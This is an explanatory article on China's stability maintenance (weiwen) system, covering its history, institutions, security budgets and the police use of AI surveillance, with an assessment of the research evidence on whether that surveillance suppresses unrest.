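# China's stability maintenance (weiwen) doctrine and its role in AI governance

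## What is stability maintenance, and how does it work?

Stability maintenance is the Chinese Communist Party's priority of preventing and containing protest and dissent. The term also covers the committees, offices, career targets and budgets used to carry out that priority. The Chinese term, *weiwen*, is short for *weihu wending* ("to maintain stability"), which some scholars translate as "stability preservation". Much of the work concerns disputes that begin small, such as a farmer taking a land complaint to Beijing, workers with unpaid wages, or homeowners refusing to make way for a developer. When such disputes draw crowds, officials call the resulting protest, riot or other collective disturbance a "mass incident". Chinese authorities now also use artificial intelligence in this work, and scholars cite the wish to prevent unrest as one explanation for the country's AI rules.

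Scholars disagree about how broadly to define weiwen. Benney (2013), in *Stability maintenance at the grassroots*, objects to counting labour camps, forced stays in mental hospitals and unofficial jails as weiwen. He reserves the word for the offices that bear the name and their work, much of which is settling local disputes. Most writers use it more loosely, for the whole effort to keep society quiet.

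### From slogan to apparatus

The Chinese Communist Party sought stability long before it set up offices to maintain it. Mao Zedong called for "stability and unity" in 1974, after eight years of the Cultural Revolution. In a 1980 speech, Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, made political stability the precondition for growing rich, as the book chapter *Rights in a Time of Anxiety about Stability* recounts. On 26 February 1989, with inflation and corruption feeding discontent, Deng told the visiting US president, George H. W. Bush, that "in China the overriding need is for stability". The slogan "stability overrides everything" grew out of that position. Just over three months after the meeting, the army crushed the democracy protests in Beijing, and by the end of 1991 communist rule had collapsed across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

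Feng (2013), in *Preserving Stability and Rights Protection*, argues that these events changed the purpose of stability. In the 1980s leaders wanted it as a condition for modernisation, and the reformers among them thought that redressing old injustices and loosening controls would help secure it. After 1989 the survival of one-party rule became the goal in itself. Feng openly sympathises with China's rights lawyers, but the Party's own language supports this reading. On the first anniversary of the crackdown, its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, told readers to preserve stability "as we would safeguard our own life".

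For a time, the favoured explanation for the growth of the stability maintenance apparatus was Zhou Yongkang, who headed the Party's central political-legal committee from 2007 to 2012. Political-legal committees are the Party bodies that oversee police, courts and prosecutors at each level of government. Zhou also sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the nine-member group at the top of the Party, and press reports described him using the leadership's fear of unrest to build a personal power base.

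Wang and Minzner (2015), in *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, checked that account against officials' careers. Their database covers everyone who chaired the national or a provincial political-legal committee between 1978 and 2013, and the police chiefs, chief prosecutors and court presidents who sat on those committees. It lists the other Party posts each person held at the time. The most important of these is a seat on the provincial standing committee, the highest Party body in a province, because Party rank largely determines who can give orders to whom.

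In the 1980s, a court president or chief prosecutor was as likely as a police chief to chair a provincial political-legal committee. From the early 1990s, police chiefs took over, and the share of chairs who came from the courts or the prosecution service fell almost to zero. Membership of the provincial standing committees shifted in the same way. By 2005, police chiefs chaired more than 40 per cent of the provincial political-legal committees, and more than half of the provinces had a police chief on the standing committee.

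All of this began before Zhou took office, and his rank was not new either. Luo Gan held the same two posts from 2002 to 2007, and Qiao Shi had combined them in the late 1980s, a relatively liberal period when reformers abolished the central political-legal committee, at least in name. Heads of the provincial committees had nearly always sat on the provincial standing committees. The committees had been powerful all along, but in the early 1990s the police came to dominate them.

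Career data can show when a change happened but not why, so Wang and Minzner rely on Party documents and Qiao Shi's speeches for the cause. These sources explicitly tie the new policy to the student movement and the fall of the communist governments. Trevaskes, in *Rationalising Stability Preservation through Mao's Not So Invisible Hand*, instead treats the period after 2003 as pivotal, when police priorities moved from serious crime to protest. The two accounts are broadly compatible because the structure dates from the early 1990s, while its staff, funding and urgency grew in the 2000s.

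### The machinery

During the 1980s, two methods of keeping order competed. In "strike hard" campaigns, police, prosecutors and judges worked together to pursue criminals quickly. The campaign of 1983 to 1986 may have led to 10,000 executions, and one suspect was executed 15 days after his arrest. Officials noticed that crime came back when a campaign ended. The alternative, "comprehensive management of public security", spread responsibility for prevention across workplaces, schools and villages, and tied officials' pay and promotion to results.

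In January 1991 Qiao Shi gathered every provincial political-legal head and representatives of 30 other organisations and told them to give comprehensive management more prominence. On 2 February the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a joint directive to the same effect. Two of its provisions accounted for most of its lasting effect.

The directive made more bodies responsible for keeping order. It created a central committee for comprehensive management, with branches down to the county and "leadership organs" in townships and villages, and placed the whole structure in the same offices as the political-legal committees. In 2007 the central political-legal committee had five member institutions: the supreme court, the supreme prosecution office and the ministries of public security, state security and justice. The comprehensive management committee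 had more than 40, including the central bank, the national tourism agency and the army. The same person chaired both committees and so could involve almost any part of government in keeping order.

The Party already judged local leaders against numerical targets, above all for economic growth. The directive's other provision added targets for social order and made them veto targets (*yipiao foujue*), so an official who missed one could lose the credit for good results in every other field. Rules issued in 1993 then required personnel departments to consult the comprehensive management leaders before promoting anyone.

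Surveys in the late 1980s had found that many police officers, facing high quotas for solving cases, left crimes unreported. The Party nevertheless extended targets of this kind to its local leaders, though slowly. As late as 1996, the central authorities were complaining that townships and villages had not set up the bodies the directive required.

Offices with "stability maintenance" in their name appeared in the late 1990s. Feng dates the central leading group for stability maintenance, and the office that runs its daily business, to 1998. Benney traces the group to the Party's alarm over Falun Gong, the spiritual movement the Party set out to destroy in June 1999. If Feng's date is right, the group predates that campaign, though the alarm may have predated both. Local branches followed, typically with five to ten staff, often on loan from other departments, and a network of informants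 and volunteers. According to Benney, higher levels gave these offices targets for resolving conflicts but no guidelines on how to resolve them, so methods vary widely from place to place.

The system reached its height under Hu Jintao, Party leader from 2002 to 2012. In 2003 the central authorities instructed that every police force from province to county be headed by a member of the Party standing committee or a deputy head of government, which made police chiefs outrank the judges in their own districts. Spending also grew. From 2007 the security services systematically targeted human rights lawyers, and from 2009 a national drive set up stability centres in townships and urban streets. Food safety, industrial accidents and ordinary civil disputes became stability issues. A deputy township head in Sichuan who resigned in 2013 said that stability work took four months of every year and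 left only four for what he called real government work.

### A villager, a petition and a promotion

Suppose a township seizes a villager's land for a development and pays her too little. China's constitution and a State Council regulation give her the right to petition higher authorities, so she goes to the county, then to the provincial capital, then to Beijing. Each visit can count against the officials at home. Yu Jianrong, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described in a 2012 essay how local governments worked under "zero petitions" targets (in English in The China Story's *China's Rigid Stability*, 2013). A township head who misses this target can fail the year's evaluation despite excellent growth figures. Returning the land would settle the matter, but the township probably took it because it needed the revenue.

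The official can pay her, a practice common enough to have a name, "buying stability". Lee (2013) reports in *Austerity, Polarity and the Prospect of Regime Change* that grassroots governments receive special funds for it. According to a popular rhyme, the payment depends on the size of the disturbance: "big disturbance big resolution, small disturbance small resolution, no disturbance no resolution".

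Officials often find it easier to put pressure on the people around a protester than to confront the protester directly. As Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien describe in *Relational Repression in China*, officials look into the protester's social ties, pick out relatives, friends and neighbours who might help, and send them as a team to persuade the protester to stop. Team members who fail, such as a cousin who teaches at the village school, risk their salaries, their jobs and even prosecution.

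The third course is force. Local governments have hired thugs to intercept people taking petitions to higher offices, deleted petitioners' case files, and detained petitioners, sometimes unlawfully. An investigation by the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, excerpted by China Digital Times, described the trade that grew up around these services as a stability "market" of liaison offices in Beijing, security contracts and payoffs, in which brokers made their living.

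The township can take any of the three courses without deciding whether the villager was right. If it pays her to avoid trouble, her neighbours notice, and the next family with a grievance has reason to bring forty people and a banner to the county seat instead of sending a letter. Wang and Minzner describe citizens "gaming the system" in this way over land, pollution and commercial disputes, often whether or not the law is on their side. If the township uses force, it leaves the original complaint unresolved and gives her a new one. Feng recounts the case of Qian Mingqi, who petitioned for nearly a decade over the forced demolition of his home and in May 2011 bombed government buildings in the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, killing several people.

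Officials can also benefit from unrest. Lee, who began four years of fieldwork on the subject in 2008, found grassroots officials citing unrest to justify bigger budgets and their own promotion. This is consistent with a system of career penalties if officials gain from visibly containing unrest but suffer badly when it reaches Beijing.

Yu called the result "rigid stability". A government that aims at absolute calm treats every march or strike as disorder to suppress, which leaves no buffer between small complaints and political crisis. He wrote that the harder local officials worked to maintain stability, the less stable their districts became. He proposed protecting people's rights first and letting conflicts surface where institutions could settle them.

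The protest figures are consistent with the claim that the evaluation system encouraged protest, but they cannot prove it. Official counts of mass incidents rose from 60,000 in 2003 to 87,000 in 2005, after which the government stopped publishing them. One estimate for 2011 is 180,000. Land seizures and demolitions would have produced more protest under any system of evaluation, and Wang and Minzner say only that the policies of the early 1990s may be partly responsible for the increase. The fieldwork on bargaining is better evidence because it shows people responding to the incentive.

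It also supports a less gloomy conclusion than Yu's. Lee argues that this bargaining has stabilised the regime by splitting protesters, reducing claims about rights to sums of money, and turning some protest leaders into informants. But she says it has also eroded official authority and created a dependence on cash that would become dangerous in a fiscal crisis. Benney, who studied 65 disputes involving stability offices, thinks these offices may sometimes be the most practical place to resolve a conflict, given how far the Party has sidelined the courts. His cases come from the Chinese media, though, which are less likely to report failures. Yu seems to have been right about the incentives, but the rupture he feared has not happened.

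### Safe China

When Xi Jinping took over in 2012, some observers expected the security apparatus to shrink. Security chief Zhou Yongkang's successor did not get a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee, and the share of provincial political-legal committees chaired by a police chief had fallen by about half since 2005. Wang and Minzner doubted that these changes meant much, because many police chiefs had moved into provincial governments at the same rank and Xi had taken charge of the security portfolio himself.

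*Integrating Stability Maintenance into Comprehensive Governance* (Trevaskes and Lin, 2024) reports that Xi's leadership now calls this work *Ping'an Zhongguo* ("Safe China" or "Peaceful China") instead of "stability maintenance". Xi ran an early version of the programme in 2004 as Party secretary of Zhejiang province, and it became national in 2013. About a quarter of China's provinces and autonomous regions have passed regulations for it since 2021.

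Hu's apparatus mainly reacted to disorder. Safe China keeps most of its functions and adds many more. It puts policing and surveillance under the same Party leadership as mediation, mental health care, basic welfare and emergency services, on the theory that a government that provides services to people can also watch them and deal with trouble early. This idea appears in the propaganda slogan "governance and service are one and the same thing".

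All the provincial regulations name political security as the main task. The phrase once suggested protection against spies and similar threats, but it now includes the security of the regime and of socialist ideology. Tianjin's regulations extend it to patriotic education and resistance to "bad culture". In 2020 the Party set up a central group to coordinate the programme, with separate teams for political security, public order, public safety and city-level governance.

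Stability maintenance is partly inspired by the "Fengqiao experience", the practice of settling disputes locally with citizens' help so that they never reach higher authorities. It is named after a township in Zhejiang whose political-legal workers Mao praised in 1963 for involving residents in keeping order. Today, village and residents' committees, volunteers and social organisations mediate quarrels and publicise the law under Party leadership. The model appeals to the Party because its older methods kept pushing complaints upwards.

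Grid management extends stability maintenance into neighbourhoods and villages. Local governments divide these into cells of roughly 200 to 500 households, each with workers who help residents with services and report on what they see. Beijing introduced the system in 2004, and it now covers nearly the whole country, with 4.5 million grid workers. They upload their reports to a local command centre, and anything that might lead to unrest goes up to a comprehensive management centre. There were more than 583,000 of these centres by mid-2022. Their staff combine this information with other records, including footage from cameras that can recognise faces and number plates, and send instructions to grid workers, officials or the police.

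Under this arrangement, officials should notice the villager with the land complaint before she buys a train ticket. A grid worker hears about the compensation at her door and files a report, and the centre sends a mediator, though it could just as well send the police or the cousin. The system may not work this smoothly. Trevaskes and Lin draw largely on regulations, official reports and the work of Chinese governance scholars, which describe what the Party wants. They call Safe China all-embracing "in design and ambition if not yet in reality".

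Foreign analysts still use the older term, weiwen, or stability maintenance. Decoding China's *Stability*, David Bandurski's 2025 dictionary entry, describes stability maintenance under Xi as increasingly merged with national security. The older term persists partly out of habit, since most of the research dates from Hu's time, but it is also more exact for some purposes. "Safe China" covers quarrels between neighbours, factory accidents and care for the mentally ill, while weiwen refers specifically to preventing protest and dissent. Chinese officials also still use the term. In the city of Chengdu, the comprehensive management centre lists stability maintenance among its functions, alongside emergency management and the handling of petitioners' letters and visits.

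## How much does China spend on stability, and what do the figures show?

China now spends considerably more on defence than on internal security, according to the government's own figures. Reporters and scholars have often said the opposite since March 2011, when Reuters ran the headline "China internal security jumps past army budget". They were right for about a decade, until defence spending caught up in 2021.

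The claim rests on a budget category called public security expenditure (*gonggong anquan zhichu*). It includes a great deal of ordinary policing and leaves out much of the work of preventing protest, though many writers treat it as the cost of stability maintenance.

### What the category pays for

China spent 1,442.0 billion yuan on public security in 2022, about $214 billion at that year's exchange rate, according to the final accounts in the Ministry of Finance's *2022年全国一般公共预算支出决算表* (2023). The police spent 832.7 billion yuan of this, or 58 per cent. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with an internal security role, spent 145.5 billion and the courts 144.1 billion. Another 72.7 billion went to prosecutors and 48.3 billion to justice departments, whose work includes public legal services and the supervision of offenders in the community.

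Much of this work is unrelated to protest. Police investigate burglaries, judges hear divorces, and the category also includes 171 million yuan for the national bar examination. About two-thirds of the police money went on general running costs. The accounts do not show how officers divide their time between watching petitioners and directing traffic, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate the cost of stability maintenance.

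The published headings also add up to 169 billion yuan less than the total. Neither prisons nor the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service) has a heading, so some of the difference may be spending on them. Analysts disagree about whether the total includes the ministry's budget.

Other parts of the budget also pay for stability maintenance. In 2022 governments spent 10.9 billion yuan on petition offices, 48.9 billion on grassroots government and neighbourhood governance, and 54.2 billion on urban management officers (*chengguan*), who enforce city rules on matters such as street vending. The Party's political-legal committees also fall outside the category. When a township sends a schoolteacher to talk her cousin out of petitioning, her salary comes from the education budget. The accounts have no heading for the cash that governments pay protesters to "buy stability".

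### The 2026 budget and the comparison with defence

The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), presented to China's national legislature in March 2026, budgets 258.269 billion yuan for central government spending on public security in 2026, up 5.9 per cent, and 1,909.561 billion for defence, up 7 per cent. The central government pays for nearly all of defence, but local governments do most of the spending on police and courts. Their share of public security expenditure was 83 per cent in 2012 and 86 per cent in 2022. The sevenfold difference between the two central budget figures therefore overstates how much more China spends on defence than on public security.

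The national total is harder to find. Adrian Zenz, a researcher on China's ethnic policy, wrote in China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (2018) that China's Ministry of Finance had dropped it from its annual budget reports, although the national statistics bureau still published it. Zenz calculated the 2017 total from a percentage on a chart. In 2026 the source is again a chart, in an annex to the Chinese text of the ministry's *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026). It shows that governments at all levels spent 1,528.6 billion yuan on public security in 2025 and plan to spend 1,566.6 billion in 2026.

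The local share of the 2026 plan is 83.5 per cent. Local governments do not raise all of this money themselves, since transfers from Beijing equalled about 42 per cent of their total spending in 2025.

National public security spending is due to rise by 2.5 per cent in 2026, less than half the rate in the central budget. Government spending overall is due to rise by 4.4 per cent. Actual public security spending may be lower than planned. The plan for 2025 was 1,545 billion yuan, as Zhu (2025) reported in the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, but governments spent about 16 billion less.

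The table compares national public security expenditure with official defence spending, in billions of yuan. The 2017 defence figure is Zenz's estimate. The 2025 and 2026 defence figures cover only the central government, which accounted for almost 98 per cent of defence spending in 2016.

| Year | Public security | Defence | Public security as a share of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 348.6 | 355.5 | 98% |
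| 2010 | 551.8 | 533.3 | 103% |
| 2014 | 835.7 | 829.0 | 101% |
| 2017 | 1,240 | 1,046 | 119% |
| 2022 | 1,442.0 | 1,475.2 | 98% |
| 2025 | 1,528.6 | 1,784.7 | 86% |
| 2026 (plan) | 1,566.6 | 1,909.6 | 82% |

Between 2017 and 2025, defence spending grew by about 70 per cent and public security expenditure by 23 per cent.

The official figures for both defence and public security understate actual spending. *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites leading estimates that put real defence spending 30 to 40 per cent above the official figure. If the gap was that wide in 2017, defence may have cost more than public security even then, though including the security work missing from the official public security total would narrow the difference. The comparison also depends on how the armed police budget is classified. Since a reorganisation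 in 2017 and 2018, the armed police have answered only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, but their budget still counts as public security. Counting it as defence would turn the near tie of 2022 into a 25 per cent lead for defence.

"Security" also has a broad meaning in Chinese budgets. The 2026 plan sets aside 800 billion yuan from special bonds for major national strategies and "security capacity-building in key areas". In 2025 the same programme paid for transport links, farmland, waterworks, underground pipes and ecological restoration along the Yangtze, so its name is not evidence of more police spending.

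### A strong state or a strained one?

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017) that the size of a security budget means little unless we also know how the state spends it and what threats it faces. She disputes the view, held by many observers, that China's rising totals are evidence of a powerful police state. Coercive capacity is a state's ability to control its population by force, measured against the challenges it faces, so it can fall even as spending rises, for example if a police budget doubles while unrest triples.

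Using data for 1992 to 2012, Greitens found that security spending was not growing as a share of the national budget and was not necessarily high by international standards. The places that struggled more than others to pay for policing overlapped with those where threats might be most acute. She also argued that raising the political standing of the police, as the Party had done since the early 1990s, did not in itself make them better at managing society. She concluded that the evidence pointed more to the limits of China's coercive capacity than to its strength.

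The international comparison depends heavily on method. At market exchange rates, China spent about $92 a head in 2013, while Greitens estimated $489 for the United States and $393 for Russia. But police wages and equipment cost less in China, so a dollar buys more policing there. Zenz adjusted for this by converting China's 2017 total of 1.24 trillion yuan at purchasing power parity, which compares currencies by what they can buy. This gave $349 billion, compared with $197 billion at market exchange rates and an estimated $165 billion for the United States.

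The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because China has more than four times as many people as the United States. Adjusting for purchasing power parity narrows the gap that Greitens found, but Zenz's adjusted totals still imply that China spent about half as much per person.

Zenz also based the American estimate on Greitens's, so both comparisons use the same count of US spending, which may be too low. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Government consumption expenditures and gross investments* (2025) puts American spending on public order and safety at $497 billion for 2022. China's total for that year, at the conversion rate Zenz used for 2017, is about $406 billion. The categories do not match exactly, but by these figures the United States spent more both in total and per head.

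Greitens and Zenz also studied different years, but they agree where their periods overlap. During Hu Jintao's second term, from 2007 to 2012, total government spending grew 51 per cent faster than security spending. Under Xi Jinping, from 2013 to 2017, security spending grew 34 per cent faster than the total. In 2018 it was reasonable to think Greitens's finding of a stable share no longer applied.

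Later figures support her. Public security's share of government spending was 5.6 per cent in 2012, about 6 per cent in 2017 and 5.5 per cent in 2022. It fell to 5.3 per cent in 2025, and the 2026 plan implies 5.2 per cent. In yuan, public security spending doubled between 2012 and 2022, but the rest of the budget grew about as fast.

Part of the decline after 2017 reflects an accounting change. The reorganisation moved firefighting and forestry units out of the armed police into a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose budget lies outside the category. Official figures show armed police spending falling from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. But the table with the 2019 figure also lists it as 118.7 per cent of the 2018 figure, which suggests that the Finance Ministry had recalculated 2018 spending on a new basis. Adding the whole emergency management budget of 68.5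 billion yuan back into the 2022 total would raise the share to only about 5.8 per cent.

Greitens's point about places that struggle to pay holds up less well, at least in Xinjiang, the north-western region home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Security spending there rose by 92.8 per cent, from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017. Zenz attributes the jump to a drive to recruit police and build police stations under the region's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo. Xinjiang's spending per head went from barely above the national average before 2009 to more than three times the average by 2017, and money no longer looked like the main limit on its police.

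After adjusting for purchasing power and local wages, Zenz estimated that spending per head in 2017 was 32 per cent above the American average in Xinjiang and 37 per cent above it in Tibet. That comparison probably would not hold under the broader American count, but the contrast within China does not depend on it. In 2012, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang together spent 2.8 times as much per resident as the rest of the country, and by 2022 more than three times as much. Spending also differs within provinces. In 2016, two Tibetan prefectures in Sichuan, where many people had set themselves on fire in protest since 2008, spent nearly three times as much per head as the province as a whole.

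This evidence does not show whether China's coercive capacity has grown, because that depends on the level of unrest as well as spending, and official counts of mass incidents end in 2005. Greitens is right that budgets alone do not prove strength, but they do not prove weakness either.

### What spending can show about repression

Xinjiang is the clearest case in which increased spending indicated repression, because the rise was sudden and Zenz could connect it to new police officers and stations. A national total is much harder to interpret because an increase could pay for riot squads, higher salaries for detectives or new courtrooms, on which governments spent 5.5 billion yuan in 2022. Local officials, whose careers depend on avoiding unrest, also have reason to ask for more money than the threat requires.

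Low spending is also weak evidence of restraint. The state spends almost nothing when relatives put pressure on a protester or when fear keeps someone from protesting at all. The accounts also omit how often police use force, whom they detain and whether the detention is lawful.

A shortage of money can make policing more abusive. Local governments pay most of the cost of policing, and many are short of revenue. Central leaders appear to worry that this is pushing some police forces to impose false or inflated fines and seize property illegally, sometimes from businesses in other provinces, a practice nicknamed "distant-sea fishing". In spring 2025 China's top prosecution office launched a campaign against such profit-seeking law enforcement. A force that raised its own money this way could look less repressive than others in a comparison of police budgets.

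## What has AI added to stability maintenance, and does it work?

AI has mostly sped up the work Chinese police, grid workers and informants already did to identify people who might cause trouble and reach them before they do. There is fairly good evidence that police use of facial recognition reduces unrest, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence for protest-prediction software is much weaker, and some of that software may never have been built.

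The forerunner of these systems is the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998 to connect police databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes AI-enabled policing as the project's latest stage.

### From a camera to a police visit

Police can intercept petitioners without AI. They keep a list of residents who might threaten stability, and when someone on it books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the local police receive an alert and send officers to stop the traveller. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) attributes this account to a local official in Sichuan. The method works only for people already on the list.

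China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, describes a Fujian Police Academy patent for a system that detects "potential mass incidents" without a list. Cameras, sound sensors and official reports supply the data. An AI model detects abnormal build-ups of people and alerts police as soon as one starts. If the model misses an incident, it reanalyses the video and sound recordings to improve its detection.

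If forty villagers gathered outside a county office over a land seizure, such a system could alert the police before anyone held up a banner. An officer would still have to determine whether the people had come to protest or were waiting in line for the office.

Other designs score individuals, including one for petitioners from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. Sensors and cameras in the places where citizens meet officials would detect raised voices and agitated faces and alert the police. The software would also rate petitioners as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, gone a year without steady work, become homeless or stayed indoors for a week. A petitioner left homeless after a developer demolished her home could therefore be rated high risk because of the loss she was complaining about.

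Grid workers supply another stream of data. Huawei has filed a patent for software that pinpoints where a grid worker took a photograph. Sichuan University has designed a system that combines video, social media and sensor readings to warn grid workers of incidents as they happen. A state-owned laboratory in Henan proposes to track "focus groups", including migrant workers and people on parole, by merging social media posts with government records and video.

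False alarms would be a problem for any of these designs, because protests are rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 ordinary gatherings in a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, while catching all 20 real protests. About 98 per cent of its 1,020 alerts would be false. Local officials might accept that, because under the veto targets a missed protest can ruin a career, while a false alarm leads to a police visit. They therefore have good reason to set the system to flag too much.

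A patent shows what its inventors think the police might want, and they may simply be hoping for a contract. China Media Project says it "remains an open question" whether all these systems will be fully deployed.

### What police have bought and what they use

Procurement records are better evidence because they show a government office preparing to spend money. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 notices and related documents on purchases of surveillance technology between 2004 and May 2020. Governments were buying it everywhere, from the largest cities to tiny hamlets. But ChinaFile called the equipment's coordination "partial at best" and its efficacy "uncertain".

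A newer study by C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, draws on more than 300,000 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, some as recent as January 2026. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the phrases the researchers searched for. One refers to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and another to an alarm that identifies people who are not Han, China's ethnic majority. The records show that security agencies ask suppliers for ethnic profiling. However, they come from the regions where control is tightest, so they are a poor guide to policing in provinces such as Hunan. They also don't show whether the equipment worked or whether anyone acted on its alerts.

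The best source on individual systems is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. One of its cases is the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, a command system that, according to press reports in 2021, was linked to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, ordered an AI platform that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms" and could pass those alarms up to the City Brain. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, won the contract.

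So a local government has ordered something close to the crowd detection in the Fujian patent. But the Zhangjiang document does not define a worrying crowd, and many of the platform's other tasks concern illegal parking, street vendors and badly parked bicycles.

Some systems are clearly in use. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The clearest political case that Ryan and colleagues describe followed the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, when police went to the homes of people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again. Police had phone trackers as well as facial recognition, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

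The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which helps police decide whom to investigate and detain. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app and concluded that police were planning and building systems with a similar basic design across China. Early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, according to Ryan and colleagues, but police had orders to follow it without question.

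Large language models are the latest addition. In 2025, many local police bureaus announced they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for tasks such as assessing risks and dispatching officers. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its version could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Ryan and colleagues judged that the use of generative AI in these networks was still at an early stage, and that it was probably most useful for sorting large amounts of data.

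Prosecutors and courts also use AI. In 2017 the central political-legal committee told Shanghai to develop a system for handling criminal cases. This system, called the 206 System, checks evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, which helps officials decide on arrest and bail. Two academics with inside access counted more than 50 variables in these decisions, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy. Under a newer Shanghai system, prosecutors must give reasons if they want to drop a case that the system recommends prosecuting.

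Court software is less closely connected to protest. A similar system in Anhui province handles theft, assault, traffic accidents and dangerous driving. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so software can hardly make convictions much more likely, though it could affect who is detained before trial. Ryan and colleagues think AI in the justice system worsens existing threats to defendants, but doubt that it creates new ones.

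### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

Whether police AI prevents protest is hard to measure because police buy more of it in places that already have protests. A simple comparison of places with more and less of it could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to avoid this problem in *AI-tocracy*.

Researchers matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global news database, with police contracts won by Chinese facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Standard deviation is a common measure of how much a quantity varies.

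Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the researchers looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it should not otherwise change what the police buy. This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38. The estimate depends partly on a random step in the calculation, and the median over 100 runs was 0.24. The conclusion that unrest leads to purchases seems sound with either estimate.

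They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures with more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut that effect by about a quarter, and by about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

This second test rests on a stronger assumption, that prefectures whose police had bought more AI did not differ in some other way that reduced protest. The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI that police buy is not. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, showed no similar effect, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make it unlikely that the prefectures were simply better run or more heavily policed, but they do not rule out that police recruited more informants in the same year they bought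 facial recognition.

The estimate is also imprecise. With all controls included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of roughly half. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, although the results looked similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

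Xu studied an earlier period and asked what governments do with better information. He theorizes that rulers who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens must use welfare and public services to keep everyone content. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, rulers can save money by detaining them and spending less on everyone else.

To test this, Xu compared counties that had completed parts of Golden Shield with counties that had not, before and after completion. After the first phase ended in 2005, public security spending in counties with the system was 11.6 per cent higher than it would have been without it. Two other methods gave increases of 3.6 and 6.9 per cent. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same counties and was about 31 million yuan a year lower than expected.

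The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received between 2008 and 2012. Political detentions there rose by about 0.095 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is about one extra detention per county every ten years. The gap between pilot counties and others had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have already detained most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

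These results assume that the two groups of counties would have followed the same path without the new systems. Xu found no difference in their earlier trends. The assumption looks safer for the camera pilots, which the authorities spread fairly evenly across provinces, than for the first phase. Xu identified that phase's early finishers from a ministry award for excellent work, and police forces that win such awards may have been growing more ambitious anyway. The spending data also stop in 2007, only two years after completion, and include ordinary policing, so the detentions are better evidence of repression.

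Xu's data end in 2017 and the contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, so neither study covers language models or the newer prediction systems. Xu mostly measured databases and cameras, and facial recognition arrived only late in the period.

Research on whether surveillance suppresses protest has produced inconsistent results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, attributes this partly to researchers grouping different technologies together. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, while algorithms let the authorities identify people and intervene. That would fit the finding that cameras did little without facial recognition. Any restraint may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people comply more when the state watches them, but the effect weakens as they get used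 to surveillance and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

### The official case

The Chinese government presents AI as a way to protect the public and deal with trouble early. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council said the technology would play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". In August 2025 it called for AI and people to work together on public security, including through early warning systems. State media prefer to report on AI's use in finding missing children. Police have used software that simulates how a child's face ages, and according to Chinese reports it has helped thousands of families find abducted children.

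Some of these benefits are surely real. A family that recovers a missing child is better off, whatever the objections to authoritarianism. An early report of unpaid wages could also plausibly bring a mediator to a building site before the workers walk out. But if the site stayed quiet, an alert system would record a success whether or not the workers got their money.

The government's supporters claim more than official crime statistics can establish. A falling total shows that police recorded fewer crimes, but not that AI was the reason, because a change in the economy, the age of the population or the way police count cases could have the same result. Chinese police have also hidden crimes in the past to meet their targets. A convincing test would compare similar places that adopted the technology at different times, preferably using surveys of victims to avoid relying on police records.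 Individual arrests, like the one in Hangzhou, show that a system can find a wanted person, but nobody reports how often these systems lead police to stop the wrong person.

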